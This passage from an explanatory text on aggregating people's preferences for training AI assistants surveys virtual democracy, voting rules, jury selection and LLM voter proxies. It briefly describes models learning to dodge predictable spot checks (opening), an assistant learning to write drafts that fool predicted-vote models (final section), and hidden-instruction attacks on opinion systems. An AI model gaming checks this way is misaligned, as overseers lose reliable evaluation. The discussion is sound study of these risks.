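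Wang and colleagues randomly checked a small share of answers during training. In each check, they replaced the reward model's score with the gold score and subtracted a penalty if the reward model had overrated the answer by too much. Checking 20% of answers with mild penalties worked better than checking 2% with penalties ten times as large, which barely improved on no checks. Random checks worked as well as the same number of checks aimed at suspicious answers. With the targeted checks, slightly more answers than expected fell just below the threshold for a check, an early sign that models can learn to avoid a predictable rule.

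Fresh labels and random checks don't help if the judges share the original mistake. A panel that can't recognise a dangerous interaction will approve it again in every round. Raters therefore need better information, and Wen and colleagues list several ways AI could provide it: breaking a task into smaller parts, generating tests for a program, writing critiques, or having two models argue opposite sides. They point out that most studies of these methods haven't tested them on subtle, misleading errors. The company could do so using drafts in which a pharmacist has already found mistakes, and compare how many of those mistakes members catch with and without AI help. The drafts should come from the trained assistant, because the mistakes that survive training are the ones members tend to miss.

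## Predicting each member and combining the predictions by a stated rule

When a company fits one reward model to its whole panel, the fitting method determines how the members' conflicting preferences are combined. The company could instead fit a separate model to each member, predict how each would vote on a new draft, and combine the predicted votes by a rule it has chosen openly. For the sleeping-pill replies, it would predict sixty votes for the schedule of doses and forty for general advice, and would then have to decide whether sixty is enough. It could also change the rule later without collecting new data or retraining the models.

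### Virtual democracy

Researchers call this approach virtual democracy. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, applied it to the choices a self-driving car might face after its brakes fail. Their data came from Moral Machine, a website that shows visitors two possible accidents and asks which one the car should choose. The method has four steps:

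1. Collect comparisons. The data contained 18,254,285 choices by 1,303,778 people, or about 14 each.
2. Fit a model to each person. The researchers described each accident by 23 numbers, which record whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, whether they are crossing legally, and how many there are of each type, from pregnant women to dogs. Each person has a weight for each number.
3. Summarise the models by averaging everyone's weights.
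4. When a new case arises, score each option with the average weights and choose the highest.

In the second step, the chance that a person prefers accident x to accident z is

Φ(w · (x − z))

where w · (x − z) multiplies each difference between the accidents by her weight for it and adds up the results, and Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution.

The third step averages the individual models because a car can't run a million models in a split second. The average model chose the same option as a Borda count over the individual models in 98.2% of cases with two options and 95.1% of cases with ten. These figures measure only the accuracy of the averaging. The researchers couldn't check the decisions against real votes because nobody knows how the 1.3 million people would have voted on the new cases. In a simulation with 20 artificial voters and five options, the models identified the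 group's true choice 84.3% of the time when fitted to 30 comparisons per voter and 92.4% of the time when fitted to 100. The researchers acknowledge that fourteen comparisons per person may therefore be too few, but they expect much of the noise to cancel out across so many people.

Noothigattu and his co-authors also prove that when a single model of this kind represents everyone, nearly all familiar voting rules pick the same option. The choice among these rules then makes no difference at the fourth step, but only because the averaging at the third step has already determined how to combine the preferences of people who disagree.

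### What averaging does to a minority

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, examine that averaging in a population made up of a majority and a minority, each with identical members. They treat a group's weights as an arrow of fixed length. If the options vary equally in every direction, the share of cases on which the groups disagree is the angle between their arrows divided by 180 degrees. For a minority of 30%, their formulas give these results:

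| Cases on which the groups disagree | Disputes that go the minority's way |
|---|---|
| 33% | 28% |
| 50% | 26% |
| 67% | 21% |
| 83% | 13% |

Under averaging, the minority always gets less than its 30% share, and it gets the least when it disagrees most with the majority. But a majority vote on each case would give it nothing.

That advantage can disappear if people misreport. The majority can exaggerate its weights until the average gives the result it wants. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority wins every dispute whenever the two groups reach a stable position, in which neither could gain by changing its report. One remedy is to pick a member at random for each case and follow her choice. The minority would then win 30% of disputes on average, and nobody would have a reason to lie. However, one eccentric member could decide any case.

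Chandak, Goel and Peters (2024), in *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, keep the models separate and share out a series of decisions, so that a group with 40% of the votes gets its way about 40% of the time. One of their rules goes back to the mathematician Lars Edvard Phragmén. Each decision adds one unit of load, which is divided among its supporters so that their running totals come out equal. The rule picks the option whose supporters would end up with the lowest total. If sixty members always want an opening with a few words of sympathy and forty never do, the sixty win six decisions out of ten and the forty win four. The researchers also fitted a model to each country's Moral Machine answers and counted each model's choices as votes. Where countries didn't already agree, the results were much fairer than those of one model fitted to all the countries'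 answers.

Taking turns works for disagreements about sympathy, but it is a poor way to settle a dispute about danger. If forty of a hundred members oppose a dose schedule because they think it could kill someone, withholding it from four users in ten doesn't meet their objection.

### Food donations and kidneys

In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues tried virtual democracy with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit that delivers donated food. Someone has to choose which of hundreds of organisations receives each donation. The lecture slides *Social Choice and AI* list the participants as three employees, six donors, eight recipients and six volunteers. Many of them answered about 100 questions, each comparing two possible recipients on seven features, such as their distance from the donor and when they last received food. Models built from these answers predicted participants' choices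 with roughly 90% accuracy. For each new donation, the system predicts every participant's ranking of the recipients and combines the rankings with a Borda count.

Participants felt confident that the models represented their beliefs, and *WeBuildAI* reports that taking part in the design improved procedural fairness. The conditions were unusually good because participants knew the work, cared about it, and answered many more questions than a Moral Machine visitor. The system was also meant to recommend a recipient, so a person could overrule it. Models built from the judgments of raters who review hundreds of drafts in an afternoon may not be as accurate.

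Rachel Freedman and colleagues used public judgments more cautiously in kidney exchange, where patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. They asked 289 workers on Mechanical Turk to compare eight simplified types of patient. Their algorithm first finds the plans that allow the most transplants and uses the public's answers only to break ties, so a bad prediction can't reduce the number of people who get a kidney. But the researchers fitted one set of weights to everybody and held no vote. Noothigattu and colleagues, who describe this work, object to using those weights as a measure of benefit. If people prefer to save a young patient over an old one 90% of the time, it doesn't follow that saving the young patient is worth nine times as much.

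### Which voting rules withstand prediction errors

Even with 90% accuracy, some predicted votes will be wrong. Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, ask which voting rules would usually give the same result on predicted votes as on real ones. They assume that each member has her own true ranking and that the predicted ranking is a random distortion of it. The probability of a particular prediction is proportional to

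φᵈ

where d is the number of pairs that the prediction puts in the wrong order and φ is a number between 0 and 1. Predictions therefore often swap two options that a member ranks next to each other, but rarely swap options that are far apart in her ranking.

Kahng and colleagues prove that the Borda count is robust to such errors. If one option leads another by a large enough margin in average Borda points, the chance that the predictions reverse their order shrinks exponentially with the number of members. The guarantee doesn't extend to rules that follow pairwise majorities whenever those majorities form a consistent ranking. Training on majority labels amounts to using one of these rules, the Copeland rule.

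Errors in predicting members' rankings can reverse a majority. Suppose 100 members rank several hundred food pantries. Sixty rank pantry A one place above pantry B, and forty rank B a hundred places above A. If the predictions swap adjacent pantries 30% of the time and almost never swap pantries a hundred places apart, they will show about 42 members preferring A and 58 preferring B. The Borda count puts B ahead in both the real and the predicted rankings, because each of the sixty gives A a one-point lead and each of the forty gives B a hundred-point lead.

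The Borda count is stable here, but it chooses the pantry that most members rank lower. A company that picks the Borda count because it tolerates errors is also deciding that broad support counts for more than a majority's preference. The proof also assumes that errors are independent across members. If the models make the same error for every volunteer, adding more volunteers won't correct the result.

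### Choosing whose judgments count

The company also has to decide whose predicted votes to include. In *Jury Learning* (2022), Gordon and colleagues leave this to the user. Their model predicts how each person who labelled the training data would label a new online comment. A forum moderator can then specify a jury, for instance one with more women and Black members because they are common targets of harassment, and the system combines the predictions for people who fit the description. When moderators and similar practitioners chose their own juries, the verdict changed on 14% of comments. This shows that the choice of jury matters, but not that the new verdicts were better.

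Storing a full reward model for every person would take a lot of storage. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, instead uses a small set of shared scoring functions and represents each person by the weight she gives each function. The assistant writes several answers, each person's weights determine how she would rank them, and a voting rule picks the winner. Adding someone new requires estimating only her weights, and Freedman cites research in which ten comparisons were enough to do this.

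Cheap additions make it practical to keep the jury up to date as values change. Freedman proposes recruiting new people regularly and dropping the oldest members. If a population's values move by at most δ a year and the jury includes recruits from the last ω years, the delay adds an error of at most

(ω − 1) × δ / 2

With five years of recruits, this is 2δ. A shorter period makes the jury more current but smaller, and a smaller jury represents the population less reliably.

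Freedman tested the system on simulated people from the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries, whose concern for values such as equality, authority and purity she set by hand. Juries of thirty chose among answers to questions about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft under four voting rules. When all the jurors came from one century, the four rules agreed in seven of nine cases. When the jurors came from all three centuries, the rules agreed on only one of the three questions. On gender equality, the mixed jury usually chose the sixteenth-century jury's favourite under two of the rules and the twentieth-century jury's favourite under the other two. The experiment suggests that the choice of rule matters most when members differ most, though it isn't evidence about history because the people were invented.

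Gârbacea argues for learning each user's preferences and tailoring answers to them, without a vote. She cites a benchmark on which personalised models did 15% to 30% better than others. Personalisation would end the panel's dispute about sympathy, since each user could have the opening they like. But Gârbacea warns of filter bubbles and psychological manipulation, and wants safety limits that apply to everyone. Somebody has to set those limits, so whether to give dose schedules to people who haven't seen a doctor would still need a collective answer.

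### Following majorities without a score

Nash learning, which gave the best welfare guarantee among methods that use anonymous comparisons, doesn't model members separately either. It starts with a model that takes two answers and predicts what share of people would prefer the first. The assistant then learns a mixture of answers that no other mixture beats, which social choice theorists call a maximal lottery. Halpern and colleagues explain that developers approximate this mixture by training the assistant against its own earlier versions. For a short list of answers, a standard optimisation method can calculate it exactly.

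If one answer beats every other by a majority, the lottery always returns that answer. On the sleeping-pill replies, it would always send the schedule of doses, even though forty members rank it last.

The lottery differs most from a single score when majorities form a cycle. In the experiment with descriptions of Paris, 70% of the simulated raters preferred romance to art, 70% preferred art to food, and 60% preferred food to romance. The maximal lottery gives romance 40% of the time, art 20% and food 40%. No topic can beat this mixture. Romance, for example, ties with itself, wins 70% of its comparisons with art and wins 40% with food, so its overall win rate is

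0.4 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.5

An exact copy of the food description would split food's 40% with the original and leave the other topics' shares unchanged. Halpern and colleagues note that a near-copy, however close, can still change the lottery.

Varying the description of Paris does no harm, but choosing medical replies by lottery would give two people who ask the same question different advice by chance. The company could still calculate the lottery's probabilities without using them to pick a reply, and treat a spread across several answers as a warning that the majorities conflict.

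### Options that nobody has proposed

A vote among three replies can't choose a fourth that everyone would have liked better. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) use a language model both to write new options and to predict what people would think of them. The goal is to summarise a population's opinions in a few statements. With 100 people and five statements, the procedure looks for a statement that some group of twenty would all rate as highly as possible, assigns it to them, and repeats the search with the remaining people.

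The researchers prove that this procedure represents groups fairly. If twenty people would all rate some other statement at least 8, even one that nobody has written yet, then at least one of them must have been assigned a statement that she rates 8 or higher. The proof assumes that the language model predicts ratings perfectly and always finds the best statement, so the researchers also had to test how well it does both.

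One study collected written opinions on abortion policy from 100 US residents and produced five statements from them. A new sample of 100 residents rated the statements, and each statement was matched to an equal share of these participants. Of the new participants, 84 felt that their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than "well" represented. This is better evidence than accuracy on held-out votes because people judged the result themselves. But they judged whether a statement described their opinion, and an accurate list of five opposing views doesn't settle what the law should be.

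### Language models standing in for citizens

In *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024) used language models to predict people's choices between policy proposals. Their data came from 267 volunteers, who made 8,719 such choices during Brazil's 2022 presidential election. They trained six models, all now old, on the choices of half the volunteers, then predicted the other half's choices from short profiles with details such as age, sex, education, location and political views.

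The best model, Llama 2, predicted 76.7% of individual choices correctly, and several others managed about 70%. A simple rule assumes that people on the left always choose Lula's proposals and people on the right always choose Bolsonaro's. The models did better than this rule in 21 of 24 comparisons. They also correctly predicted 65% to 77% of choices between two proposals from the same candidate, where the rule doesn't apply.

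Predictions for the whole group improved much more. Gudiño and colleagues calculated how often each proposal won its comparisons. The choices of a random 5% of participants, about 13 people, explained roughly 30% of the variation in these win rates across the full group. Adding predicted choices for more people raised this to about 75%. When the sample was a quarter of the participants, adding predictions gained only 7 to 10 percentage points, so the predictions helped most when few real choices were available. These results are for the 267 volunteers, not for Brazil as a whole.

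A good estimate for the group can hide poor predictions for some of its members. All six models predicted liberals better than conservatives and centrists, and people with a college education better than those without. The researchers trained the models on equal numbers from each side of these comparisons, so a shortage of examples can't fully explain the differences. Reversing the order of the two proposals also changed some predictions.

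In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) extends the approach to Swiss political parties. He builds a model of each lawmaker from parliamentary records, then has the models of a party's members discuss an issue and produce a joint statement. No single person can confirm that the statement represents the whole party, whereas a citizen can check a model of herself. The thesis also studies attacks in which someone hides instructions in a submitted opinion to make the system amplify some views or suppress others.

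### Objections to predicted votes

Fitting a model to each member doesn't remove the mistakes in her votes, such as hasty refusals of drafts written in clumsy English. Noothigattu and colleagues quote earlier researchers' hope that individual moral mistakes will be "washed out in the aggregate". That can happen when members make different mistakes, but not when they share a prejudice. But separate models make some faults easier to find, because the company can see whose predicted votes depend on whether the English is clumsy. It can then ask those members to judge the same drafts slowly, and correct their models without changing anyone else's.

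A more basic objection is that when the company predicts a member's vote, the member herself hasn't voted, seen the draft, heard the arguments or agreed to the result. *What if I Don't Like any of the Choices?* uses the assignment of students to schools to argue that collecting individual preferences can hold back progress towards social justice. A parent who ranks five schools can't use the ranking to demand a better school nearby. Feffer and colleagues also cite arguments for combining votes with deliberation, in which people can change one another's minds.

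The company can answer part of this objection by letting members inspect their models, correct predictions and withdraw. The food rescue participants' confidence in their models suggests that some people would accept a stand-in they had helped to build. But a member who lets the company predict her views on tone hasn't agreed to let it predict her views on dangerous drugs, and she may want to withdraw her consent once she sees how the company uses her model.

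Members of small or unusual groups are also harder to predict, because a model that uses data from other people tends to make rare views look more like common ones. Freedman's shared scoring functions have this weakness if none of them captures what a minority cares about, and collecting more comparisons from that minority won't help unless the company also adds a new function. The company should therefore ask such groups more questions, measure prediction accuracy for them separately, and stop relying on the predictions where they remain poor.

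Finally, someone still has to choose the voting rule, the jury and the options. No choice is neutral, and Qiu (2024), in *Representative Social Choice*, proves that versions of Arrow's theorem apply even when a rule is applied to only a sample of people and issues. Members could vote on the rule, but they would need a rule for that vote too. The company can let members choose the rule before they know which cases are coming, publish the choice, and check how often another rule would have given a different answer.

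### Sending divided cases back to the group

Predicting members separately also shows the company which cases it should not decide by prediction. Suppose each prediction of a member's vote is right 90% of the time, as in the food rescue project, and the errors are independent. A predicted majority on a panel of five is then much more reliable when the predicted votes are lopsided. The table assumes 10,000 drafts a month and two minutes of each member's time per draft:

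| Predicted vote | Drafts | Chance that the panel would reach the predicted verdict | Members' time to review them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 7,000 | 99.1% | 1,167 hours |
| 4–1 | 2,000 | 95.3% | 333 hours |
| 3–2 | 1,000 | 77.5% | 167 hours |

If the company relied on predictions alone, about 380 verdicts a month would differ from the panel's. Sending back only the 3–2 cases would reduce that number to about 155 and take a tenth as long as a full review. Sending back the 4–1 cases as well would reduce it to about 60 and take three-tenths as long.

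The company could use some of the time saved to get better judgments. If members spent ten minutes on each 3–2 case instead of two, the work would take 833 hours, half the time needed to give every case two minutes. They could read a pharmacist's note, discuss the draft and suggest a reply that wasn't on the list. Their rulings would then add something that predictions from their earlier votes could not.

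Referral takes time, and some decisions can't wait. When a car's brakes fail, there is no time to consult anyone, but a charity can often spend a few minutes deciding where to send a van of food. Someone asking about sleeping pills may need a reply before the panel meets, so the company would have to give a provisional one, such as advice to see a doctor. Even that reply would favor the members who want a doctor involved until the panel rules.

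A predicted split also can't reveal a problem that none of the members has noticed before. If a draft contains a dangerous drug interaction, the models may predict five votes to pass it, and the company would never send it back. Training the assistant to win predicted votes would make this worse, because the assistant would learn to write drafts that the models predict will pass unanimously. The company should also send the panel a random sample of the drafts on which the models predict agreement, and have a pharmacist check some of them. Reviewing one in twenty of the 5–0 cases would take the members about 58 hours a month.
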